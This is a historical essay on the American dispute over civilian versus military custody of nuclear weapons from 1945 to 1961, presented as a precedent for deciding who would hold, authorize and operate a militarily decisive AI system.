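# Civilian versus military custody of nuclear weapons as a precedent for control of AI

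## What it means to hold a nuclear weapon

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Army had them. Over the next two decades American officials argued about who should physically keep the bombs in peacetime, which is a separate question from who should decide when to use them. A 1946 law gave the bombs to a civilian agency, and in 1948 President Truman refused to move them to the armed forces. But by 1961 the armed forces had about 90 percent of them, according to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012).

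Both questions could come up again over artificial intelligence. An AI system would be militarily decisive if it, or the lead it gives, would let its holder defeat or coerce any rival. Such systems are hypothetical, which is the main reason to look for a precedent, and the atomic bomb is the obvious one. A single government suddenly had a weapon that no rival could match. Scientists understood it best, and officials had to work out from scratch whether soldiers should have it. They argued in memoranda that are now largely declassified, so we can see what they feared and which of their arrangements lasted. An AI system differs from a bomb in important ways, including that anyone with access can copy it as a file, and how far the precedent applies is debatable. But the nuclear case at least shows that we should ask who would hold the system, who could order its use, and who could actually make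 it run.

### Custody, authority and ability

People tend to use the word "control" for three different things. Custody is physical possession of a weapon, with the duties of guarding, accounting for and maintaining it. Use authority is the right to order a weapon's use, which a person can have without ever going near one. Technical ability is being able to make the weapon work, which takes the right parts, trained people, an aircraft or missile and, in later decades, a code.

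Around 1950, custody of American nuclear weapons, the authority to release them and the ability to assemble them each belonged to someone different. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made the weapons from 1947, had custody. Only the president could release them. The AEC did not have enough staff to get a bomb ready by itself, so it depended on military personnel. At Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) counts eleven AEC employees and roughly 500 military personnel, including about 200 guards and two assembly teams of 77 technicians each.

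Later arrangements split custody in odder ways. As late as 1969, state National Guards manned more than half of the active air defense units in the continental United States, some of them armed with the nuclear version of the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile. Guardsmen were not employees of the Department of Defense, so they could not have custody of the warheads. A federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads.

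Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the president could order the Atomic Energy Commission to hand bombs over to the military for whatever use he thought the country's defense required. The documentary project President and the Bomb points out in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that this clause is about who has the weapons, and that the Act contains nothing on who may order their use. Even so, people often cite the clause as the legal basis for the president's power to launch a nuclear attack.

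### The six duties of a custodian

The fullest early definition of custody came from the Military Liaison Committee, which Congress had created in the 1946 Act as a channel between the armed forces and the AEC. On 26 and 27 May 1948 the committee gave the AEC a list of what it took the word to involve. A custodian would have to:

- account for weapons and their components, nuclear and non-nuclear;
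- protect them physically in storage;
- carry out operational and routine inspections;
- repair components where necessary, so far as the custodian was capable of it;
- make weapons available for training combat personnel, through inspections, drills and maneuvers;
- make weapons available for scientific observation and study, so that their design, storage or use could improve.

Most of this is warehouse work, and none of it concerns the decision to drop a bomb. Two organizations can also share the work. At Site Baker, the military did the inspection and maintenance under AEC supervision, while the AEC remained the custodian. The last two duties were contentious. Officers thought that men who had never handled, assembled and repaired a bomb could not rely on it in battle. The AEC's weapon scientists doubted that the military could learn to recognize what needed improving.

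Four organizations appear throughout this history. The AEC had five full-time civilian commissioners and a civilian general manager. The Secretaries of War and the Navy set up the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project (AFSWP), a joint military body, in January 1947. Its first head was General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. AFSWP trained servicemen to guard and service the weapons, and by 1950 about 1,500 of its people could do so. The Department of Defense began in 1947 as the National Military Establishment, with James Forrestal as the first secretary over the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the services' senior officers, advise the president and the secretary, and in the early years they pressed hard for custody.

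The AEC no longer exists, but its successors still share the work with the military. According to a 2020 Department of Defense handbook, that department has custody of a weapon for most of its life, while a branch of the Department of Energy designs, builds and dismantles it.

### Civilian custody and civilian control

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons means that an agency outside the armed forces possesses them. It is distinct from civilian control, which means that the armed forces are subordinate to political leaders, whoever possesses the weapons. The United States today has civilian control without civilian custody. According to Wellerstein, the military more or less owns the stockpile, and a civilian president has to authorize any use.

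Keeping nuclear weapons away from soldiers does not make a country democratic. Slocombe (2006), in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the Soviet Union gave the KGB, its security service, physical control of its first nuclear weapons. Slocombe, a former US under secretary of defense, finds that political leaders of every kind distrust complete military control.

In the American debate, people often used "civilian control" for both custody by a civilian agency and command by a civilian president. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, sent by a White House aide to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961, included a short history of the custody question condensed from an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paper. The history opens under the heading "Maintaining Civilian Control" and then describes how the AEC lost custody of the weapons. It quotes an AEC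 chairman who regarded a transfer in April 1951 as the end of the Commission's "civilian responsibility" for part of the stockpile, even though President Truman, who ordered the transfer, was a civilian.

The National Security Act of 1947 also strengthened civilian control. It put the services under a secretary appointed from civilian life and barred from the post anyone who had been on active duty as a regular commissioned officer in the previous ten years. This weakened the case for a separate civilian custodian, since the generals now answered to a civilian in their own department. According to the Department of Defense history, the change made the transfers that began in 1950 easier.

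Formal authority over nuclear weapons, like possession of them, doesn't settle how much control a civilian president has in practice. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the elected president alone can order a nuclear attack but depends heavily on someone else for information and for the criteria for deciding. If the military provides these, it has enormous influence over the decision.

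### The always/never dilemma

A state with nuclear weapons wants them always to work when the proper authority orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) treats this always/never dilemma as central to nuclear command. An enemy who thinks a first strike could leave the arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. Even one accidental or unauthorized detonation, meanwhile, could set off an escalation that nobody can stop.

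In *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, Arceneaux (2015) distinguishes several ways things can go wrong on the "never" side. Accidents result from sloppy handling or faulty design. Unauthorized use occurs when someone subverts the chain of command for private ends, or when a field commander in a crisis decides that firing is the only way to avoid defeat. Such a commander may be loyal, so screening out people of bad character won't solve the problem.

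The dilemma is that making a nuclear weapon more certain to work when ordered can conflict with preventing its accidental or mistaken use. Predelegation gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, so they can respond even if an enemy kills the leadership first. It also makes someone more likely to fire out of confusion in battle. A safety switch helps prevent accidents, but it is one more part that can fail when the weapon is needed. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, recounts that the Army resisted extra switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason.

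Separate custody involves the same tradeoff. Keeping bombs in a civilian store makes it harder for an overeager general to use them, but it also delays their use by anyone else. In April 1947 the delay mattered very little, because the United States had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. It mattered more as the stockpile grew and the Soviet Union got its own bombs.

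Writers on nuclear command distinguish two ways of handling the dilemma. Under assertive control, leaders wait until late to give the people holding the weapons the ability to use them, while under delegative control they do so early. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), explains the difference by what happens when the leadership goes silent. An assertive system fails safe, with the weapons unusable, while a delegative system fails deadly, because the people holding the weapons can still fire them.

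Narang also thinks that the two-way split has misled people, himself included. Any state that is going to use its weapons must at some point give its forces the ability to fire them, whether or not it also gives them the authority, so the useful question is when. The United States did so in peacetime during the Cold War. A missile submarine's crew could fire even if it lost contact with Washington, although being able to fire did not give the crew the right to. China, so far as outsiders can tell, would wait until very late in a war, perhaps until after a nuclear attack on its own territory. Asking when seems better than using the two-way split, because a state can keep tight control of its weapons in peacetime and loosen it within days of a crisis. The leaders who keep that control need not be civilians. Arceneaux notes that military rulers ran Pakistan for most of its nuclear history.

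Custody is one of several tools of assertive control. Feaver's 1992 book, *Guarding the guardians*, traces American policy from assertive control in the 1940s to delegative control between 1953 and 1958, and then to a resurgence of assertive control from 1959 to 1962. Yet the AEC's share of the stockpile fell below 10 percent in those last years, so leaders were reasserting control by means other than civilian possession. One was the coded lock, or permissive action link, which lets a soldier hold a weapon that he cannot arm without a code.

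Locks also have limits. Feaver ranks the equipment below the rules about who has the codes, and the rules below the people who are supposed to follow them. He warns that tighter control from above gives subordinates more reason to find work-arounds that their superiors may not know about.

### Bombs in two parts, and bombs in one

Whether two organizations can share a bomb depends partly on its design. Early American bombs had a removable core of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), called the nuclear capsule, which was separable from the casing, high explosive and electrical system. Without the capsule, the high explosive could still go off, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion. Crews put the two parts together shortly before use. They assembled the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian (Donnell 2011, *A Robust Approach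 to Nuclear Weapon Safety*), and in later designs they could insert the core in flight, by hand or by machine.

In February 1950 a B-36 bomber developed mechanical trouble over British Columbia, and its crew jettisoned a nuclear weapon over the Pacific before bailing out. Four similar accidents followed that year. Weaver judges that these early accidents carried no risk of a nuclear detonation, because the nuclear material stayed separate from the rest of the weapon until shortly before intended use.

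Because the nuclear capsule could be removed, custody of a single bomb could be divided. During 1950 Truman let the armed forces store, guard and account for the non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The AEC kept the capsules in the continental United States, ready to be flown out quickly once the president approved. A commander overseas could have the casing, the trained crew and the bomber and still have no atomic bomb. In this arrangement, the AEC's possession of the capsules limited the bomb's use without any code or lock.

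Sealed-pit weapons, which arrived in the late 1950s, ended the practice of storing the core separately. The manufacturer builds the core into the weapon, and it stays there in storage. According to Donnell, the casing protects the fissile material, and the weapon needs much less maintenance and can be ready sooner. But engineers could no longer rely on the simplest safety measure, taking the core out. They had to use switches and sensors to keep electrical energy away from the explosive. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them. A Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

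With sealed-pit weapons, whoever had the casing had the whole weapon, so the AEC could no longer let the Air Force take a bomb while keeping back its nuclear components. Wellerstein is wary of concluding that this technology ended civilian custody, because designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the main concern. The dates support him, since Eisenhower authorized the transfer of enough nuclear components to match the military's stock of casings in June 1953, years before sealed-pit weapons came into service.

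## How the 1946 Atomic Energy Act gave the bomb to a civilian agency

On 13 July 1945, three days before the first atomic test, an Army general signed a receipt for the test's plutonium. The Department of Defense history treats this as the first transfer of a bomb's nuclear components from the scientists of the Los Alamos laboratory to the Army. The transfer changed little in practice, because the laboratory was already part of the Army's Manhattan Project, which General Groves commanded. When the war ended a month later, the project had the laboratories, the factories and whatever bombs and bomb parts existed, and no law specified who should have them in peacetime.

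In the spring of 1944 Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American bomb effort, pressed for a postwar atomic commission of scientists and other civilians. He took the idea to Vannevar Bush, the effort's civilian director. According to *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons*, an Arms Control Today article by Szilard's biographer William Lanouette, Bush passed it on to President Roosevelt, adding that experts, not politicians or the military, should run the commission. In the summer of 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on postwar atomic policy, proposed a nine-member commission with five civilians, two members from the Army and two from the Navy.

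### The May-Johnson bill

Kenneth Royall, a lawyer and general in the War Department, and William Marbury, a private attorney the department had consulted, turned the committee's ideas into a bill. Bush and James Conant, another civilian leader of wartime science, helped with the draft, according to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013). Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill, and on 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

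The bill would have created a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy administrator to run it day to day. Serving officers could sit on the commission and hold both full-time jobs. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the officers as a fallback for cases where the president declared a threat to security, but the Department of Defense history mentions no such condition. The commission would own the raw materials, plants, patents and technical information, and anyone who disclosed that information would face heavy penalties.

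May's committee in the House held a single day of hearings, with Groves and Bush among the witnesses for the bill. Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, were furious. They had put up with Army control during the war and did not want it in peacetime. In their petition, they also complained that the commission would answer to nobody, not even the president, and that its security rules could hide decisions people might want to criticize. The bill required the commission to promote science and the general welfare but included no way to enforce this.

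The scientists set up a federation in Washington with a small office and one secretary, and won support from the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a group of trade unions. Some of the scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported. May gave them a second day of hearings. His committee then sent the bill to the full House, though TIME's *Hold That Monster* considered it certain that the bill would not pass unchanged. Truman dropped his support before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who chaired the Senate's new committee on atomic energy, introduced a replacement bill.

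### How military was the bill?

Opponents attacked May-Johnson as a "military" bill, which Wellerstein calls not entirely true. The commission would have been a new body outside the Army. Bush, who had wanted experts in charge, helped write the bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, thought it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. A commission that answered to nobody would have been a bad idea even if every member had been a civilian.

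Still, the critics were partly right. The War Department helped draft the bill, and a president could have appointed generals to both full-time jobs. Because the commissioners would have worked part-time, the people in those two jobs would probably have held most of the power. The bill allowed military control without requiring it, which would not have reassured anyone who already distrusted the Army.

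### The arguments for civilians, and Groves's reply

One argument for a civilian agency came from democratic tradition. Byron Miller's 1948 article on the law, quoted in the Department of Defense history, summarized it as a fear that men trained in obedience and discipline would not be responsive enough to the public. McMahon put it more strongly in a national radio broadcast in March 1946, warning of a "militaristic oligarchy". Lanouette thinks Groves strengthened the scientists' case when he refused to give Congress classified information about the bomb. Legislators could expect more such refusals if the Army kept the program.

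The scientists also wanted to work freely. Miller describes their dread of arbitrary decisions by officers who did not understand the research and showed little interest in learning about it. Some of this dread dated from the war. In 1943 the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher protested against the Army's "militarization" of Los Alamos, and under the resulting compromise the scientists did not have to wear uniforms. The government had a practical reason to listen, because the work could not continue without the scientists' cooperation.

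In 1946 the United States was proposing that an international body take charge of the world's uranium, and the scientists also argued that other countries would join only if civilians ran the American program. This argument had weakened by September, a month after the Act became law, when the chief American negotiator told Truman that he saw no agreement in sight.

The case for scientific freedom is a good reason to keep officers out of laboratories, but it has little bearing on who holds finished bombs, because soldiers can guard a warehouse without restricting physicists' work. The democratic argument does apply to the bombs themselves. But Congress was settling research, factories, patents, secrets and weapons in one law, so it did not decide custody separately. According to TIME's *All Over Again*, the senators' question came down to whether civilians or the military should guard the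 secret of the bomb, which is a different question from who should hold the weapons.

Groves objected specifically to civilian custody. He also thought McMahon's bill was weak on security and gave the military too small a role, according to Atomic Archive. He disliked the requirement that commissioners serve full-time because he expected part-time positions to attract more eminent people. The armed forces could also point out that the Army had just run the Manhattan Project successfully.

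In February 1946 Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. Wellerstein doubts that the ring worried Groves much, but the story badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. According to a history from Y-12, part of the Oak Ridge complex, McMahon's first draft had promised the "free dissemination" of basic scientific information. In April his committee added a strict new category of secret, "restricted data", and gave the military an official place beside the commission. The House added FBI investigations of staff and the death penalty for the worst breaches of secrecy.

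By then the War Department and most of the bill's critics in Congress had what they wanted. The Senate passed it on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* quoted the physicist Wendell Furry as saying, "The bill is terrible but not as bad as it might have been."

### What the Act set up

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the president appointed the AEC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act did not explicitly require commissioners to be civilians, but it barred them from any other employment, which ruled out serving officers but not former ones. Lewis Strauss, one of the first five, had been a rear admiral.

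The Act did require the director of the AEC's Division of Military Application, which dealt with weapons, to be a member of the armed forces, and it waived the laws that would have stopped a serving officer from taking the job. But it confined officers to this one division, whereas May-Johnson would have let them run the whole agency, and the commissioners could decide how much of their power to delegate to the division.

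Senator Arthur Vandenberg created the Military Liaison Committee because he did not want "a single closed door" between the AEC and either the military or Congress. The secretaries of war and the navy could appoint as many officials from their departments as they wanted. The AEC had to consult the committee on everything the committee considered military, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. Under the act, if the committee thought the AEC was harming the services' interests, it could complain to the two secretaries, either of whom could take the matter to the president for a final decision. Lanouette argues that the committee undermined the AEC's independence and soon dominated its discussions of weapons policy.

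Congress gave itself a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members of the same party from either chamber. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". After Groves's refusals, the right to know what the AEC was doing was a real gain, but the committee had no power to veto the AEC's actions.

### A default that the president could change

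The Act gave the AEC custody of the bombs through several provisions, though no clause says so explicitly. It made all fissionable material the AEC's property and required the president to transfer all atomic weapons and their parts to the AEC. It also barred any person from making or acquiring an atomic weapon without the AEC's authorization, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, or more if the offender meant to injure the country. The Act's definition of a "person" included "the United States or any agency thereof", except the AEC, so the Army needed the AEC's authorization to acquire a bomb, just as a private company would.

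The AEC had no such protection against the president. Section 6 allowed it to make bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The same section let him order the AEC to hand weapons over to the military, with no limit on their number and no date for their return. He did not have to declare an emergency or consult the commissioners, and they had no right to refuse. He could also authorize the armed forces to make their own atomic weapons.

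Congress could have written a stricter rule for transferring weapons to the military, as it did for commercial licenses in the next section. Before the AEC could license any commercial use of atomic energy, it had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects, and the report then had to be before Congress for ninety days while it was in session. The president could transfer the entire stockpile to the Air Force without any such wait.

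This is why The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* describes the AEC as holding the weapons "by default". Lanouette goes further, saying the clause undermined the AEC's monopoly over weapons from the start. That seems right legally, but the default had some effect in practice because the military could not use bombs it did not have. Civilian custody gave Truman a physical means of enforcing his August 1945 order that nobody drop another bomb on Japan without his express authority. Anyone who wanted to change the arrangement had to persuade him first, but it was only as strong as the president's wish to keep it. Congress revised the Act in 1954 without substantially changing the clause, and the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2121* still has it almost word for word, with "Department of Defense" in place of "armed forces".

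### The handover

Truman chose David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, as the AEC's first chairman. The commissioners first met in November 1946. They received the Manhattan Project's stockpile over the last weeks of the year under Executive Order 9816 and took charge of the whole program on 1 January 1947. The Senate had not yet confirmed Lilienthal, and his hearings that winter were bitter. The program he had taken over was in poor shape. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, calls it little more than the "remnants" of the wartime organization (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972).

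Military officers had wanted tighter security in the Act, but its secrecy rules also hindered the armed forces. Bomb casings counted as restricted data, so anyone who wanted to look at one needed a full FBI investigation. According to Wellerstein, this at first left the military without casings to practice on.

The services began asking for the weapons before the transfer to the AEC was complete. From December 1946 the Secretary of the Navy and the chiefs of the Army and the air forces argued for military custody, but they failed because the executive order gave the AEC all of the Manhattan Project's weapons. The AEC thought the order had settled the question. Groves, by then head of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, later suggested that the AEC and the Secretary of Defense ask the president to transfer everything to the services. The law allowed the president to do this without another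 vote in Congress, and in 1948 the armed forces tried to change Truman's mind.

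## The 1948 dispute over moving the bomb to the armed forces

In the summer of 1947 an Army colonel, Gilbert Dorland, was personally responsible for the weapon parts at Sandia Base, outside Albuquerque, where AEC scientists and military crews were learning to assemble bombs. He took his orders about those parts from Carroll Wilson, the AEC's civilian general manager, although his Army superior was the general who commanded the base. Hewlett and Duncan describe this arrangement as at least a semblance of AEC custody.

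That August the AEC and the Military Liaison Committee tried to settle who was responsible for what at Sandia. Groves pointed out that the AEC's local manager could not really take responsibility for the stockpile unless he also commanded the troops guarding it. Groves and a naval officer on the AEC's staff then drafted a joint directive, which worked well enough on the base. But the committee was still dissatisfied, because in a crisis the services would have to get the country's most powerful weapon from another agency. On 12 November 1947 its chairman, General Lewis Brereton, wrote to Lilienthal that the armed forces could be ready to use the bombs at all times only if they had actual custody.

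### Were the bombs too complicated for soldiers?

The proposal reached Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, who thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. In December the Military Liaison Committee partly conceded this. It told the AEC that the services did not yet have the staff or training to keep the stockpile ready and proposed a gradual transition.

According to *The Formative Years*, an official Department of Defense history of the defense secretary's office, the AEC refused to give up the bombs because the military lacked technical competence, but the military could hardly become competent without them. Military assembly teams trained under close AEC supervision and had to return every bomb at the end of each exercise.

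For the moment, though, Bradbury was right. Even General Carl Spaatz, the Air Force chief of staff, who strongly favored military custody, admitted in March 1948 that he did not know enough to be confident that the armed forces could take over at once. The AEC's staff treated the problem as temporary. In February they advised keeping custody for the present and reconsidering the next year, and in March the AEC proposed a joint program to train servicemen to inspect the weapons and monitor their condition. But at a meeting in Los Alamos in May, Bradbury argued that the military could not become qualified to recognize what needed improving in a bomb, so custody should stay with civilians.

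If the problem was temporary, the AEC would eventually run out of reasons to refuse. Lilienthal began to rely on a different argument, telling the committee on 3 March that custody was more than a jurisdictional question between two agencies and that only the president could decide it.

### A compromise that failed

Donald Carpenter, a former vice-president of the Remington Arms Company, replaced Brereton in April 1948. In late May he took the AEC's commissioners to New Mexico for three days to watch the training and hear both sides. He concluded that servicemen could already do all of a custodian's work except the scientific monitoring that leads to better designs, and that AEC technicians could do this monitoring if they kept regular access to the weapons.

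Carpenter also considered the danger of an officer acting on his own. He wanted the military to hold the bombs, but with two separate chains of command for releasing them from storage. The secretary of defense would send the order down both, so that nobody below him could release a weapon alone. This would have replaced civilian custody with a procedure that served part of the same purpose.

General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves as head of AFSWP, drafted the case for the transfer on a different principle, that one chain of authority should run "straight and clean" from the president to the units that would fight. He wrote that when two authorities controlled one function, people might fail to act through confusion rather than bad will. His point about confusion is fair, but a second chain of command would be useful as a check only if it could delay an order from the first.

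Lilienthal turned the proposal down on 18 June. He said that the drawbacks of a transfer would outweigh its benefits and that the real questions concerned basic policy. One commissioner, Lewis Strauss, still hoped for a deal and urged Forrestal to talk to Lilienthal before going to the president. The two men had lunch at the Pentagon on 23 June but did not reach an agreement. Forrestal's public relations office had prepared a press release announcing the transfer in case they did. According to the Department of Defense custody history, Lilienthal conceded just one point that week, which was that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at military bases overseas.

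The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin on 24 June, and Truman soon sent B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany, while the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. When Forrestal met all the commissioners on 30 June, Vannevar Bush argued that they should identify any technical difficulties standing in the way of a transfer and train people to deal with them. The commissioners still preferred to wait, and the two sides agreed only to put the question to Truman.

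Truman had more or less decided the question before Forrestal asked him for a hearing on 15 July. Earlier that spring, according to Wellerstein (2025) in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, he had told the commissioners that the military perhaps had a point, though he did not want to discuss it then. But on 30 June he told his counsel, Clark Clifford, that he would oppose moving the bombs for as long as he was in the White House, and that the military would get them only by his particular order, when they were needed. Forrestal's record of Truman's reply to him is quoted in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975). Truman said he intended to keep the decision to use the bomb in his own hands, and did not propose "to have some dashing lieutenant-colonel decide" when to drop one.

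Forrestal answered that the military did not intend to deny the president his freedom of action. But Truman was worried about a junior officer with a bomb within reach, and assurances from the secretary of defense could do little about that.

### The White House meeting of 21 July

The hearing before Truman lasted fifteen minutes, according to Lilienthal's notes at the National Security Archive (1948). Forrestal came with Carpenter and the secretaries of the Army and the Air Force, and Lilienthal brought the other four commissioners. Forrestal's deputy began reading a long letter aloud. Truman snapped, "I can read," when the deputy wanted to go on to the supporting papers.

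The letter asked for the whole stockpile and gave four reasons:

- Divided authority was dangerous. The AEC had the bombs while the armed forces had to assemble and deliver them, and in a surprise attack this could lead to mistakes, confusion and delay.
- Men who would use a weapon in combat had to know it and trust it, which took constant handling and inspection in peacetime.
- The military could store the bombs in the best strategic locations, where crews could get them quickly once the president approved their use.
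- Users who knew the weapon well would help the scientists to improve it.

Lilienthal also had a letter, but he could see that Truman did not want to hear another one, so he spoke about the presidency instead and handed the letter over at the end. The letter defended the existing arrangement on the technical grounds that bombs needed special handling the military might not be able to provide, but added that all technical questions were subsidiary. Lilienthal told Truman that the president had to decide as "Chief Magistrate", not just as commander of the armed forces, and that the law already let him transfer weapons whenever he thought it necessary. Forrestal's diary entry, published by the National Security Archive as *Meeting at the White House* (1948), records Lilienthal as arguing that the bomb was an instrument of destruction with the widest international and diplomatic implications,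 that the law creating the AEC dealt with the president's constitutional position, and that the AEC could look after and develop the weapons more efficiently.

The Air Force secretary, Stuart Symington, tried to help Forrestal by comparing the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after customers complain. He also said a Los Alamos scientist had told him the law did not let the military have the bomb, and that the scientist probably didn't think they should use it anyway. Truman said he didn't think they should use it either, unless they absolutely had to. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, by now secretary of the Army, objected that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy went to weapons, which made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Truman promised a decision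 soon and said this was no time "to be juggling an atom bomb around".

Most of these details come from Lilienthal, who was delighted by how badly the other side had done and may have made them seem clumsier than they were. But Forrestal, in a much drier entry, agrees with him on the main point, that Truman said the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he meant to keep it.

Truman's remark about killing civilians is a reason for the president himself to decide whether to use the bomb. Forrestal had not disputed that, since he was asking for custody of the bomb and not authority to use it. Truman's case for civilian custody also depended on his worry about the lieutenant-colonel, which was that an order from Washington might not restrain someone who already had the bomb.

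Lilienthal also suspected that the military were using the custody dispute to get answers to questions Truman preferred to leave open, such as whether he would use the bomb at all and against what targets. He had some reason to think so, because in May Royall had asked the National Security Council for a decision on whether the United States intended to use atomic weapons in a war. That request led in September to the policy paper NSC-30.

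### Why Truman refused

Truman told his cabinet on 23 July that he would leave the bombs in civilian custody. In a public statement the next day he called custody, along with research and development, "the proper function of the civil authorities". He gave Forrestal fuller reasons in a letter that arrived on 6 August, citing public policy, the close relation between custody and weapon research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the general world situation.

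Forrestal recorded another motive in his diary. He wrote that Truman had told him privately that the decision had to do with the November 1948 presidential election and that they could look at the question again afterwards. Civilian control of atomic energy had been popular with voters in 1946.

The election probably affected the timing, but it does not explain the refusal very well. When Forrestal tried again in September, before the vote, Truman put him off. In April 1949, five months after winning, Truman told the AEC's scientific advisers that he had decided against military custody and that the decision would stand as long as he had anything to do with it. The firmest statements of principle call for some caution because they come from Lilienthal, who most wanted to hear them. He heard about the April remark from Robert Oppenheimer, and he is also the source for what Truman said to Clifford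 in June. But the comment about the lieutenant-colonel is in Forrestal's own record, and Truman did not give the military a complete bomb until April 1951, well after the election and during the Korean War. It seems more likely that he mentioned the election to Forrestal to soften a refusal he would have made anyway.

James Webb, the budget director, objected on more practical grounds, telling Lilienthal that giving atomic bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. On 25 May he had watched Truman hand each of the Joint Chiefs written instructions that included a reprimand, apparently because Forrestal had been unable to make them obey earlier ones. The day after the July meeting, Webb wrote more mildly to Truman that the AEC was better equipped for the job and that the services were still quarrelling over their roles in atomic warfare. He also thought that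 public opinion favored the existing arrangement and that the AEC was doing excellent work on weapons and on plans for handing them over in an emergency. He recommended leaving custody with the AEC "at least for the present".

Webb's worry weakened the military's best argument, the principle of unified command. Forrestal and Nichols wanted unified command, but the services had not agreed on who would be in charge. The Navy resented the Air Force's near monopoly on delivering the bomb, and Spaatz had recently proposed that the Air Force run AFSWP, which reported to each service chief separately. A transfer in July 1948 would have replaced a division between the AEC and the military with a division among the services. Wainstein and colleagues think these quarrels may well have hardened Truman's attitude. The timing is consistent with that, since Truman was still saying in the spring that the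 military might have a point and had made up his mind by the end of June.

### What custody changed in practice

The United States had few bombs, though both sides talked as if it had an arsenal ready for use. When the AEC first reported to Truman on the stockpile, in April 1947, its staff left the number of bombs blank in the written report. Lilienthal told him in person that there were about 13, which shocked Truman. By 1948 there were 56, all in AEC custody.

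Forrestal's argument about speed was weak in 1948, because the AEC was not the main cause of delay. Air Force planners could count on only two assembly teams for the immediate future, and they expected each team to finish one bomb every 24 to 36 hours. At that rate, assembling all 56 bombs would have taken four to six weeks. General George Kenney, head of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's atomic bombing force, warned that a single bomber carrying an atomic bomb could take up to five days to take off, and a full group could take up to thirty days to attack. He wanted the Air Force to control the stockpile, but he also wanted a simpler bomb, more bombs and more trained teams. Even if the military had held the parts, the same two teams would not have had the bombs ready much sooner. Forrestal's argument became stronger as assembly got faster, because any delay in getting the bombs from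 the AEC would matter more.

The argument about storage sites was better. In September military leaders told Truman that facilities for atomic bombs in Britain would save ten days in an emergency, far more than transferring custody of bombs stored in New Mexico could have saved. Lilienthal had already admitted that the AEC could not keep custody at overseas bases, so anyone who accepted the case for moving bombs abroad would find it hard to insist on civilian custody there.

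The claim that soldiers needed custody to learn about the bomb turned out to be wrong, and so did Bradbury's claim that they could not learn. After the refusal, the service chiefs told AFSWP to train enough people to take over whenever the president allowed it. Under a May 1949 agreement, its men did the routine work on both nuclear and non-nuclear parts at the storage sites. By 1950 nobody seriously doubted their competence, which they had acquired while the AEC still had legal custody of every bomb. The argument about research was also weak on both sides, because soldiers could report faults in AEC bombs, and AEC scientists could have examined Air Force bombs, as Carpenter had proposed.

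By 1950, two of the four reasons for civilian custody in Truman's letter had lost most of their force. These were the technical ones, the link with weapon research and the efficiency of the existing arrangements. The political reason remained. Custody by an agency outside the military made it harder for anyone in uniform to use a bomb without the president's order.

Civilian custody gave limited protection against the military taking a weapon without authority. At Site Baker, military personnel outnumbered the AEC's eleven employees by more than forty to one, and the guards and assembly teams were all military. The other sites were staffed the same way, and the AEC had no plan to change this. Groves had complained about this arrangement in 1947. The eleven civilians could refuse to release a weapon and could telephone Washington, but they could not have stopped 200 armed guards who had decided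 to take one. Their presence still had some value, because an officer who wanted a bomb without authority would have had to defy another agency openly, in front of witnesses who did not answer to him. That might well have deterred a rash lieutenant-colonel, though it would not have stopped a conspiracy that included the garrison.

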